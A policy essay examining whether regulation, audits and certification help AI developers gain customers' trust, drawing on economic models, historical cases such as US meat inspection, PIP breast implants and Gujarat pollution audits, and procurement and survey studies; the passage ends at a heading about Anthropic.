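*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, studies customers who deal with the same developer repeatedly. It defines trust as checking less often. Checking takes effort, and customers can check every time, check less after several good experiences, or give up on a developer after several bad ones. The developer either builds safe AI or risks a penalty.

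In one set of simulations, the penalty was 0.1 and the cost of safety was 0.5, so the penalty alone could not deter anyone. When checking was cheap, developers still became safe, because an unsafe one lost most of its later sales. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a user gained from safe AI, developers alternated between safe and unsafe. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and most users eventually stayed away from AI. This supports the idea that small fines can be enough if customers learn about breaches cheaply and then leave.

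Another result, however, is that a market can remain stuck with unsafe products and no buyers, whatever the penalty, if unsafe AI does users more harm than good. Developers don't want to pay for safety when nobody is buying, and nobody wants to buy while the products are unsafe. A strong penalty keeps a trusting market safe once it exists, but it may not create one, because some users would have to buy before developers had a reason to make their products safe.

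These results describe hypothetical populations, using numbers chosen to illustrate the possibilities rather than estimated from any market. The 2024 game doesn't let users choose between developers, so it leaves out most of what a competing AI company cares about. The 2026 game treats the regulator as a fixed penalty.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) replaced the imaginary people in the 2024 game with AI agents. GPT-4o and Mistral Large played as user, developer and regulator, with the same payoffs. When the agents played once, letting users judge the regulator's record made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and the Mistral agents less trusting. The pattern changed again over ten rounds. Because the results depend so much on the choice of model, they are better evidence about the models than about how hospitals or banks would behave.

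### Keeping the worst sellers out

A regulator can also set a minimum standard and ban anyone who falls below it, as many governments do with doctors. *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) shows when this helps, starting from Akerlof's problem, in which the best sellers leave the market first.

In a hypothetical market, the quality of 100 doctors runs evenly from 0 to 100. A doctor of quality q could earn q thousand dollars in another job and is worth 20 + 1.5q thousand dollars to patients. With no standard, the price settles at $80,000. Doctors above quality 80 leave because they could earn more elsewhere. Those who stay have an average quality of 40, so they are worth an average of $80,000 to patients, which equals the price. The working doctors' total value to patients, minus what they could have earned elsewhere, is a gain of $3.2 million.

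Now the state bans doctors below quality 10. If everyone else stays, the average quality is 55 and the price is $102,500, which is enough to keep even the best doctors. Banning the worst ten doctors therefore brings back the best twenty and raises the total gain to about $4.3 million. If the state instead bans everyone below 50, the price rises to $132,500, but the total gain falls to about $2.9 million. That is less than with no standard, because the ban removes many mediocre doctors who were still worth more to patients than they cost.

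The better half of the doctors would nevertheless prefer the stricter rule, because each of them would earn $30,000 more. Leland found that an industry allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high, whereas the usual worry is that companies will weaken it. Which happens presumably depends on whether the companies writing the rule already meet it and whether they expect it to remove competitors.

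The blog Healthcare Economist works through Leland's algebra and lists three conditions that favour a minimum standard: buyers care a great deal about quality, they don't cut back much when prices rise, and better quality is cheap to provide. A hospital buying AI clearly meets the first. The second is doubtful while the hospital can still manage without AI. The third depends on the promise, since encrypting records is cheap but delaying a new model can be extremely expensive.

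Other economists have narrowed Leland's conclusions. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that such quality problems are common, but showed that licensing isn't always desirable if better sellers have lower rather than higher opportunity costs. Shapiro found that even the best standard generally keeps out some products that some consumers would like to buy. Akerlof's problem is therefore a reason to consider a minimum standard, but isn't enough to justify one.

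### Tests that reassure buyers without improving the product

In these models a rule helps by making products better on average. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) argued in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* that a rule can increase sales even if it does not improve average quality. They studied approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has seen test results and approved the sale. The US system for approving new medicines is the best-known example.

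In the model, not even the company knows exactly how good its product is. Suppose the product has succeeded in four of ten early trials, which suggests a success rate of 40%, and the regulator requires 41%. Without a regulator, the company would sell the product at once, because more tests cost money and don't improve it. With a regulator, it has to run another test. A success raises the estimate to five in eleven, or 45%, which is high enough. A failure lowers it to 36%, and the company must either test again or give up. The company and the regulator disagree only slightly about how good a product should be, but the disagreement forces the company to produce information it would not otherwise have paid for.

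The information then reaches buyers. A longer working version, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), models customers who use one product at a time, learn about it from experience and can switch to another. Because customers are less uncertain about approved products, they are more likely to start using one, and they switch sooner to one that is better or cheaper. The effect could be larger for real hospitals and banks, which are usually averse to risk, unlike the customers in the model.

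The result about switching depends on how the researchers set up the problem. In the simplest models of learning by trial, uncertainty makes a new product more attractive because a customer can drop it if it disappoints. That reasoning is less convincing when a company must rebuild its software around a new supplier's AI model before it can find out whether the model is good.

Carpenter and colleagues listed other limits. They left out much of the cost of approval, and they assumed that customers see and understand the test results. They also left out products that suddenly cause serious harm, the risk that frontier AI laws address. If customers think the regulator has been fooled or is working with the company, the extra confidence disappears.

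Their regulator can force a company to run tests and can keep the product off the market. In terms of the deterrence condition, a company that fails to satisfy the regulator loses everything it would have earned from the product. The Illinois audit is a much weaker deterrent because a bad report doesn't stop the developer from selling. It would be a mistake to expect such an audit to create the confidence that approval creates in medicines.

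### When the newcomer gains most

Established companies often have an advantage because customers already trust them, and a believable outside check makes that advantage less valuable. This works against the advantage that large, established companies seem to get from a rule with a fixed cost.

Even if every supplier in the hospital example already provides the $15,000 of data protection, the hospital might be 90% sure that a famous supplier does and only 10% sure that an unknown one does. It would then pay the famous supplier $94,000 ($40,000 plus 90% of the extra $60,000) and the unknown one $46,000. If a believable inspection covered both, the hospital would pay either one $100,000, so the famous supplier would gain $6,000 per contract and the unknown one $54,000.

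With the same $900,000 compliance cost, the yearly results are:

| Supplier | Rise in price per contract | Compliance cost per contract | Change in profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, 300 contracts | $6,000 | $3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Famous, 100 contracts | $6,000 | $9,000 | −$3,000 |
| Unknown, 30 contracts | $54,000 | $30,000 | +$24,000 |
| Unknown, 10 contracts | $54,000 | $90,000 | −$36,000 |

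An unknown supplier needs 17 contracts to break even on compliance, while a famous one needs 150. The moat argument therefore holds for an unknown supplier with ten contracts, but not for one with 30, which gains more per contract than a famous supplier ten times its size. A universal rule most benefits companies that are big enough to pay for compliance but not yet trusted.

There is some evidence from the labour market. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Law and Marks, which found that professional licensing helped minority workers in occupations where quality is hard to judge. A licence gave customers and employers a better basis for judging workers than prejudice. An unknown AI developer also suffers when buyers rely on a general impression, though its position is not the same as that of a worker facing discrimination.

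A voluntary certificate could help newcomers too. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, described how certification spreads from the best sellers downwards. Suppose four suppliers offer services worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000 and $40,000, and buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay each supplier the average, $70,000. If a certificate costs $5,000, the best supplier buys one and charges $100,000. Buyers then pay the other three $60,000 each, their new average, so the second-best supplier also does better with a certificate. The third follows, and only the worst goes without. If the certificate costs $15,000, only the best two buy one, so an expensive certificate can leave decent suppliers grouped with the worst.

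Under a voluntary scheme, an already trusted supplier can skip the inspection. A universal rule makes it pay for the inspection and gives its rivals the same assurance. The famous supplier in the example could charge $48,000 more than the unknown one before the law, and nothing more afterwards. It would keep an advantage only in whatever the inspection doesn't cover.

A minimum standard can also reduce the value of a good reputation less directly. In the earlier example of reputation, a company that could secretly save $100 per customer on safety work needed a premium of $200 to stay honest. Suppose a law reliably enforces the first $60 of that work. Cheating then saves only $40, so a premium of $80 is enough to keep the company honest, and competitors can force its price down. But *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) shows that if some companies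 are going to cheat anyway when their costs jump, a higher minimum standard can either raise or lower the price of high-quality products.

A developer known for its safety work may give up part of its lead when it asks for a rule that covers all developers. It might accept this loss to enlarge the market and to stop its rivals from endangering its reputation.

### Paying for a rival's accident

Customers who can't check AI companies individually may judge them as a group. If one developer's model leaks thousands of medical records, a hospital might cancel its contract with a different developer because it can't tell whether that developer's model could leak records too.

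Suppose five developers of equal size share the market, and a serious accident at any of them would cost the industry $10 billion in lost sales, or $2 billion each. One developer could spend $50 million to make an accident at its own company less likely by one percentage point. That would save the industry $100 million on average, but the developer would save only $20 million, so it doesn't spend the money. If a rule makes all five spend it, each saves an average of $20 million from each of the five reductions in risk, or $100 million in total, and is $50 million better off after paying its share.

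When one company's accident can reduce other companies' sales, a company wants its competitors regulated even if the rule doesn't slow them down or raise their prices. The motive is strongest for the largest company, because it has the most sales to lose. It also gives large developers an honest reason to object when a law exempts small ones, though the objection would look the same if the large developers simply wanted to burden small competitors.

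AI companies don't always share a reputation. After a leak at one developer, some customers might move to a rival they consider safer, especially if they have a reliable way to tell the two apart. Believable audits of individual companies would therefore weaken the shared reputation that gives those companies a reason to support audits for everyone.

An industry could also police itself. Gehrig and Jost's *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (1995) found that sellers can have good reasons to set and enforce their own quality standards, especially if there are few of them and checking quality is cheap. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, but checking them is expensive, as Anthropic's billion-dollar plans with Accenture suggest. An industry body also can't compel a developer that refuses to join, and an accident at that developer would still hurt the members.

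## What happened when other industries sought oversight to win customers?

American meatpackers lost almost half of their exports in a single year because of a bad reputation they all shared. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, an illness people catch from worms in undercooked meat. The bans applied to careful and careless packers alike, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882.

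The largest packers, the Chicago companies Armour, Swift and Morris, did not ask for inspection at first. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) says they feared that supporting it would look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They began to support inspection once they saw that they could present inspectors as an extra safeguard. An Armour representative later said that inspection "acts as a guarantee by the government". Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, regards the meat laws as cronyism, but his account contains some of the better evidence that inspection won back customers.

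Foreign buyers decided which inspection was good enough. In 1890 Congress introduced checks on live animals and salted pork for export, after an Armour lobbyist persuaded members to make the checks cheaper for the packers. Germany and other countries kept their bans because nobody would inspect carcasses. In 1891 Congress required inspectors to examine animals for export both before and after slaughter. Germany went on protecting its own producers, but other countries lifted their bans, and exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. Inspection probably doesn't explain all of that growth, but it removed the official reason for the bans.

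The 1891 law also offered voluntary inspection of meat for sale in other American states. The government's stamp raised the price of the Chicago packers' products by an eighth to a quarter of a cent. Taxpayers paid for the inspectors, who worked mostly at the larger plants. As a result, many small packers couldn't get the stamp and had to compete against meat that carried it. The number of meatpacking firms fell from 1,367 in 1889 to 1,080 in 1899, though the depression of 1893 and cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago must account for part of the decline.

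The large packers lost money when an inspector condemned a diseased animal, and they secretly sold some of the condemned meat domestically until Congress introduced penalties in 1895. A company that wants oversight to win customers can evidently still cheat on it.

The 1891 law had support both from the large packers and from small companies that hoped to restrain them. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the law partly to local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to refrigerated beef, and to farmers who sold cattle to the big packers.

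### Who gained from the 1906 law?

In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in the Chicago plants, and meat sales fell. Congress responded by making federal inspection compulsory for all meat sold across state lines or abroad. According to Legal History Blog's *Newman on Progressive-Era Meat Inspection* (2018), the big packers welcomed this because they thought it would restore their reputation and that the costs might drive out small competitors. When the agriculture secretary promised a gathering of packers "the most rigid and severe inspection on the face of the earth", they applauded loudly.

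The meatpackers persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for inspection, but failed to win a right to challenge inspectors' decisions in court. They also had a fair complaint about their smaller rivals. A manager at Morris told Congress that uninspected firms had "a tremendous advantage" because nobody condemned their animals.

Newman writes that the number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. That figure comes from a trade paper and is hard to reconcile with the 913 plants that federal inspectors covered by 1926, even though one company could own several plants. Other figures suggest that the big packers gained a smaller, temporary advantage. Their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, then fell to 58% by 1929. Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth in 1906 to over 9% in 1910.

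Better evidence of harm comes from Maryland, where some would-be packers had brought their plants up to the federal standard but still could not sell outside the state, because the inspection service had no money to send an inspector. About 600 inspectors were working at the four biggest companies at the time. The Maryland packers got an inspector only after a US senator took up their case. A shortage of inspectors can therefore keep a small company out of a market even when it meets every requirement.

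Whether the 1906 law won customers is much less clear. Meat exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, and recovered only when European governments began buying for the First World War. Newman blames *The Jungle* for the fall. If that is right, eight years of compulsory inspection did not repair the damage abroad. The packers' problem in 1891 was much easier to solve than a scandal, because buyers had asked for a particular check and agreed to buy once they got it.

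### Medicines and the confidence effect

Drug makers mostly did not ask for the approval system that now governs them. Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, recounts that makers of patent medicines, the often worthless remedies sold directly to the public, blocked a stronger federal law for years. Then in 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug worked.

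Economists have argued mainly about how much harm this system does. Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the 1962 law significantly reduced the flow of new medicines and left the public worse off. Peter Temin replied in 1980 that much of the decline had happened before 1962. Later work, according to Law, again found that FDA approval reduces the supply of new drugs, including a 1981 study by Steven Wiggins. Companies whose drugs are already on sale benefit from this reduced supply, whether or not they wanted the 1962 law.

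This dispute over how many medicines reach the market doesn't settle how much approval adds to patients' and doctors' confidence. Carpenter's formal model shows how approval could increase sales, but it doesn't measure any increase. It seems very likely that people take unfamiliar pills more readily because a regulator has examined them. This effect is hard to measure because every new prescription drug in the United States must go through the same process, so there are no comparable unapproved drugs.

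### Approval that was followed by money

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try out new financial products on real customers under its supervision. It admits some firms and not others, so the two groups can be compared. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that young financial technology firms struggle to raise money because investors know much less about a new product than its makers do, and because nobody is sure how regulators will treat it.

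In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found that entering a regulatory sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising any by 50% (from 20% to 30%, for example). Firms entered at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had just entered with those still outside and separate the effect of entry from a general boom in financial technology. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive, and they patented more.

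The regulator chooses which firms to admit to the sandbox, and it may be good at spotting firms that are about to succeed. Admitted firms also get help understanding the rules, so they may attract money because compliance costs them less, with no change in trust. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found benefits for the wider industry, which makes it less likely that investors just moved their money from firms outside the sandbox to those inside.

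Private certification can also accompany commercial success. ISO 9001 is an international standard for how a company manages quality, for example by writing down its procedures and correcting recurring mistakes. A company hires an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular product.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived grew faster than the surviving non-adopters.

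Matching makes the two groups alike only in what the researchers could observe. A company that expects large new orders, for example, has more reason to pay for a certificate than one whose owner plans to retire. The standard may also have made some companies better run. Customers' trust is therefore one of several possible reasons for the difference, and this study is weaker evidence for the effect of trust than the sandbox study is.

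### Two certificates that misled people

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private organization that certified their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He checked more than 500,000 popular sites against the ratings of SiteAdvisor, a service that tested downloads for spyware and gave sites single-use email addresses to see whether spam arrived. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites as untrustworthy.

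In Viscusi's example, the best sellers buy a certificate first, but that happens only if bad sellers fail the test. When nearly anyone can pass, a site that nobody trusts has the most to gain from a seal, while a famous shop hardly needs one. TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict because, as Edelman (2006) pointed out, certifiers earned money for each certificate they issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

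TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to change something first. Its standards covered whether users could make an informed choice about their personal information. A site could perhaps meet those standards by disclosing unpleasant practices in its privacy policy, while shoppers took the seal as a general sign of honesty. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but the tests were mostly automatic.

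A compulsory certificate failed far more seriously than TRUSTe's voluntary seal. European law required makers of breast implants to obtain a certificate from a "notified body", a private organization that governments authorize to assess medical devices. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body (Taylor Wessing, 2017). PIP then filled implants with industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants by the time they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

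TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Patients could hardly have known that, since a certificate on an implant suggests to most people that somebody has checked what is inside.

Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the fraud. A French court ordered it to pay damages in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. In another appeal, in 2021, French judges ordered it to compensate more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes the judges as finding an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made. Comparing those two numbers would have taken very little effort. German courts rejected every claim, the last in September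 2023, according to a statement by the certifier in EuropaWire (2023). The same statement said that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

The threat of lawsuits was therefore too uncertain to make certifiers much more careful. However, Mezher (2017) noted in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal heavily influenced the revision of Europe's medical device rules.

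### What happens when companies can't choose their auditor

PIP chose and paid its own certifier, as most audited companies do. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited company does neither. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. On paper the rules were strict. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports.

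Factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The average audit cost a factory about $480, but properly taking and analysing the samples would have cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently making up the numbers. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on them, and lost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the factories, picked at random, under new rules:

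- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter $700.

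The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at factories under the old rules, without warning the factories' auditors, to find out how false the ordinary reports were. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other particles in the air. The colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

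The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from bringing in more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers themselves measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Factories averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a legal limit of 30, so this would be an improvement but would leave the average factory far above the limit. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall fall shrank to between 0.11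 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, apparently because honest reports put them at the greatest risk of a penalty. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator responded over 70% of the time by threatening to close it or cutting off its utilities. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

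Duflo and colleagues estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though reported pollution jumped just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. It is the best evidence here on whether outside audits deserve customers' trust, though it did not measure that trust.

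### Conditions for success, and how far they apply to AI

The checker's incentives explain more of the difference between the successes and the failures than whether the law required the check. The law required both PIP's certificate and Gujarat's original audits, which failed, while ISO 9001 is voluntary and its adopters did well. TRUSTe, TÜV Rheinland and the old Gujarat auditors all depended on fees from the companies they assessed. ISO certifiers do too, but the buyers there are often businesses that can see for themselves whether deliveries are late or faulty, so they would presumably soon stop valuing a meaningless certificate. Buyers of credence goods can't check quality themselves, so they can't correct a lax certifier.

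The check also has to cover what buyers are worried about. European governments refused to reopen their markets to American meat until American inspectors examined the carcasses. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, assessed the production process for breast implants, when patients cared about the gel inside them. AI customers could easily make the same mistake as those patients if they took a good Illinois audit as a sign that their data is safe.

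Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. Meat without an inspection stamp couldn't legally cross a state line, and the Gujarat factories reduced their pollution where they expected punishment. In Illinois, where the fines are small, acting on an unfavorable audit would mostly be up to the developer's customers.

These cases resemble AI in different ways:

| Case | Similar to AI | Different from AI |
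|---|---|---|
| Meat inspection | A few large companies share a reputation with many small ones, and inspectors work on site | Vets had established tests for disease, and taxpayers paid |
| Drug approval | A hidden fault can do severe harm | The regulator can forbid the sale, and an approved drug stays the same while AI models change often |
| UK sandbox | Unknown newcomers need somebody to vouch for them | The study measured investment, not sales |
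| ISO 9001 | Business buyers rely on a check of how a supplier is run | Buyers often notice poor quality themselves |
| TRUSTe | Customers rely on promises about personal data | It certified many websites, most of them far less closely watched than a frontier developer |
| PIP | The law makes a company hire its own assessor | Anyone with a laboratory could test the gel |
| Gujarat | Private auditors check companies for a regulator | Instruments can measure pollution in a day |

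Meat inspection is the closest precedent for evaluators who work inside AI companies. To keep inspectors independent, the inspection service recruited them by examination, moved them between plants and sent supervisors on surprise visits. Inspectors still took home free meat, and because packers paid for overtime, a plant could offer more overtime to inspectors who were "reasonable". METR takes no money from Anthropic, which avoids the overtime problem, but Anthropic still chose METR as an evaluator.

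The Illinois audits resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one, since each developer will hire its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues thought auditors may guard their reputations better in markets with only a few large firms, which would help in AI, but they doubted this is enough without official oversight. Some of the auditors' work would also be harder to repeat than in Gujarat. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, much as the colleges took a second water sample, but it would find it harder to repeat a judgment about whether a company took its own safety policy seriously.

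## Do buyers reward AI suppliers that accept oversight?

A large organization rarely leaves the choice of an AI supplier to one person. If the hospital in the earlier example wants software to write up doctors' notes, its doctors, security staff, lawyers and finance department will all have a say, and most of them can stop the purchase. Outside oversight of the supplier can affect the decision at several stages:

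| Stage | What the hospital does | What outside oversight can do |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Drops suppliers that cannot meet basic conditions, such as signing the contract that US health privacy law requires from companies handling patient records | Admit or block a supplier |
| Security questionnaire | Asks, often in hundreds of questions, how the supplier encrypts data, controls staff access and handles breaches | Speed up the purchase, because an auditor's report answers many of the questions |
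| Evidence | Requests documents such as a SOC 2 report (an accountant's opinion on security controls) or a certificate for ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI) | Block a supplier that has none |
| Legal review | Checks which laws apply to the purchase and whether the supplier is in trouble with a regulator | Block a supplier or reassure the lawyers |
| Contract | Negotiates terms on data, lawsuits, inspections and model changes | Set minimum terms, or replace the hospital's own inspection |
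| Pilot | Lets a few doctors try the software | Very little, because a pilot mostly shows whether the software is useful |
| Renewal | Compares price, performance and incidents with what rivals offer | End the contract after a bad audit or a penalty |

The contract turns some of the supplier's promises into duties. A data clause can forbid the supplier from training models on patients' records. An indemnity makes the supplier pay if, for example, a publisher sues the hospital over copied text in the software's output. Audit rights let the hospital inspect the supplier or send someone else to do so. A notice clause requires the supplier to warn the hospital before changing or retiring a model, which matters because the hospital tested a particular version.

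A supplier with thousands of customers can't host an inspection for each of them, so it usually offers an independent auditor's report. If 200 customers would each spend $20,000 on an inspection, one $500,000 audit that they all accept saves $3.5 million. Suppliers therefore have a reason to accept audits even if no customer will pay extra for one.

Regulators sometimes require buyers to demand inspection and audit rights from their suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to secure these rights over the companies that run their most important technology. An AI supplier that refuses to grant them can't win those contracts.

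The usual questions concern data, security and reliability, which the Illinois audit mostly leaves out.

### Governments as customers

The US government requires cloud services to pass a formal security assessment before federal agencies can use them, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Traditionally, a supplier needed an agency to sponsor it before it could be considered for assessment, which was difficult for a company with no federal customers.

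In August 2025 FedRAMP opened a fast track for AI assistants. To qualify, a product had to be in demand within government, be available through the purchasing schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing, and be able to meet the security requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP accepted ChatGPT Enterprise, citing demand from more than five major agencies, and expected it to pass the lowest level by early November. At the end of December, GSA's *AI in action* (2025) still gave January as the date for the first three AI approvals. It also listed a plan to end the sponsorship requirement, which should help newcomers.

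OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had reached the next level, Moderate. This approval makes later sales quicker because agencies can reuse the same evidence, though each agency still makes its own decision. The approval gives OpenAI a lasting advantage only if its rivals don't get it too. FedScoop reported that GSA had already approved OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models for its purchasing schedule.

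The White House budget office has added its own conditions for federal AI purchases. In April 2025, it told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and to avoid contracts that make it hard to switch suppliers. In December 2025, it told them in memorandum M-26-04 to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality from the language models they buy. A hospital might be glad that its supplier has had to meet the data rule, but it would probably care much less about the neutrality rule.

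Britain has a cheaper entry requirement, a certificate called Cyber Essentials. Since 2014 central government has required suppliers to hold it for many contracts that involve personal or sensitive data. It covers basic protections such as firewalls, software updates and control over who can log in. The simpler version costs a few hundred pounds and relies on a self-assessment that an outside body reviews. A small company can afford it, but few buyers would choose one bidder over another because of a certificate that both must have.

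American cities and states have asked AI suppliers to describe their own products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, gives suppliers a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. Completing it has become an initial requirement for joining the coalition or selling to its members. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed 19 suppliers and officials and examined 39 completed FactSheets. Officials wanted help assessing risk, but suppliers often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. Many answers lacked the technical detail officials needed, and the coalition's own reviewers mostly checked that the form was complete.

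Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about lawsuits and competitors and had little incentive to write more in their FactSheets. They would presumably have had that incentive if frank answers reliably won contracts. The researchers still found the FactSheets useful for starting a conversation. The suppliers they interviewed all had 200 employees or fewer, so their experience may be a poor guide to how governments treat OpenAI or Anthropic.

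### Experiments on managers and users

Experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause, because researchers can change what people know about oversight and keep everything else the same. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) ran an early one in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, they surveyed 1,245 managers at American healthcare, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees.

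Each manager read a short text about AI. About a fifth, picked at random, read a version that mentioned safety, privacy and bias but no laws. The others read about one of four kinds of regulation:

- a proposed federal law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, that would make companies report how they use AI and what effects it has
- the agency that oversees their own industry
- existing laws, such as those on negligence and discrimination
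- California's new privacy law.

The managers then said how many of their business processes would use AI in the following year, and the average was 3.4. Reading about the proposed federal law lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%, and a reminder of existing laws lowered it by at least as much. The drop was mainly among companies with less than $10 million in revenue. All four texts made managers give safety more importance.

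Managers did not plan to spend less on AI overall. They planned to shift money towards developing an AI strategy, mostly away from training staff and buying AI packages from outside suppliers. The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports the same trade-off between concern and adoption. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* cautions that the study measured intentions, not behaviour.

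The texts mostly described burdens on the businesses that use AI, so this result may be less discouraging than it looks for an AI company that hopes regulation will bring in customers. A retailer reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act would learn that it might have to file reports itself, whereas the Illinois law puts the work on the developer. In the text closest to supplier oversight, healthcare managers read that the FDA would examine AI products before companies sold them. Across the three industries, the texts about industry agencies had no clear effect on adoption, so oversight by a familiar agency didn't seem to put managers off especially or make them more eager to buy.

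*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which tested labels on AI systems. The 330 participants, recruited online, were asked to spot skin cancer in photographs, decide on loan applications and identify fake hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, they could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

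Some participants saw no information about quality. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores too. When six of the ten systems were bad, a randomly chosen system was right 45% of the time, and one with a high score was right 65% of the time. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so using AI made sense only with the scores.

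The scores helped participants avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in how many there were, but participants used AI about as often as before. Another group could tell for certain which one of ten systems was good, yet they used it for only about 58% of decisions and earned around 20% less than if they had always used it.

The result is more encouraging for a supplier trying to win customers from a less reliable rival than for one hoping that a law covering every large developer will enlarge the market. But the participants were individuals who earned about ten cents per correct answer and faced no risk of being sued for a wrong one. A bank that currently forbids its staff to use AI might react quite differently to a trustworthy audit.

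Studies of trust labels on AI products disagree. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one that found higher trust and another that found no effect. One proposed explanation is that labels do little for a system people already trust. If so, an outside check would help an unknown supplier more than OpenAI or Anthropic. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also calls the evidence mixed, though it notes that seals on shopping websites have increased trust.

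### Did safety win Anthropic its customers?

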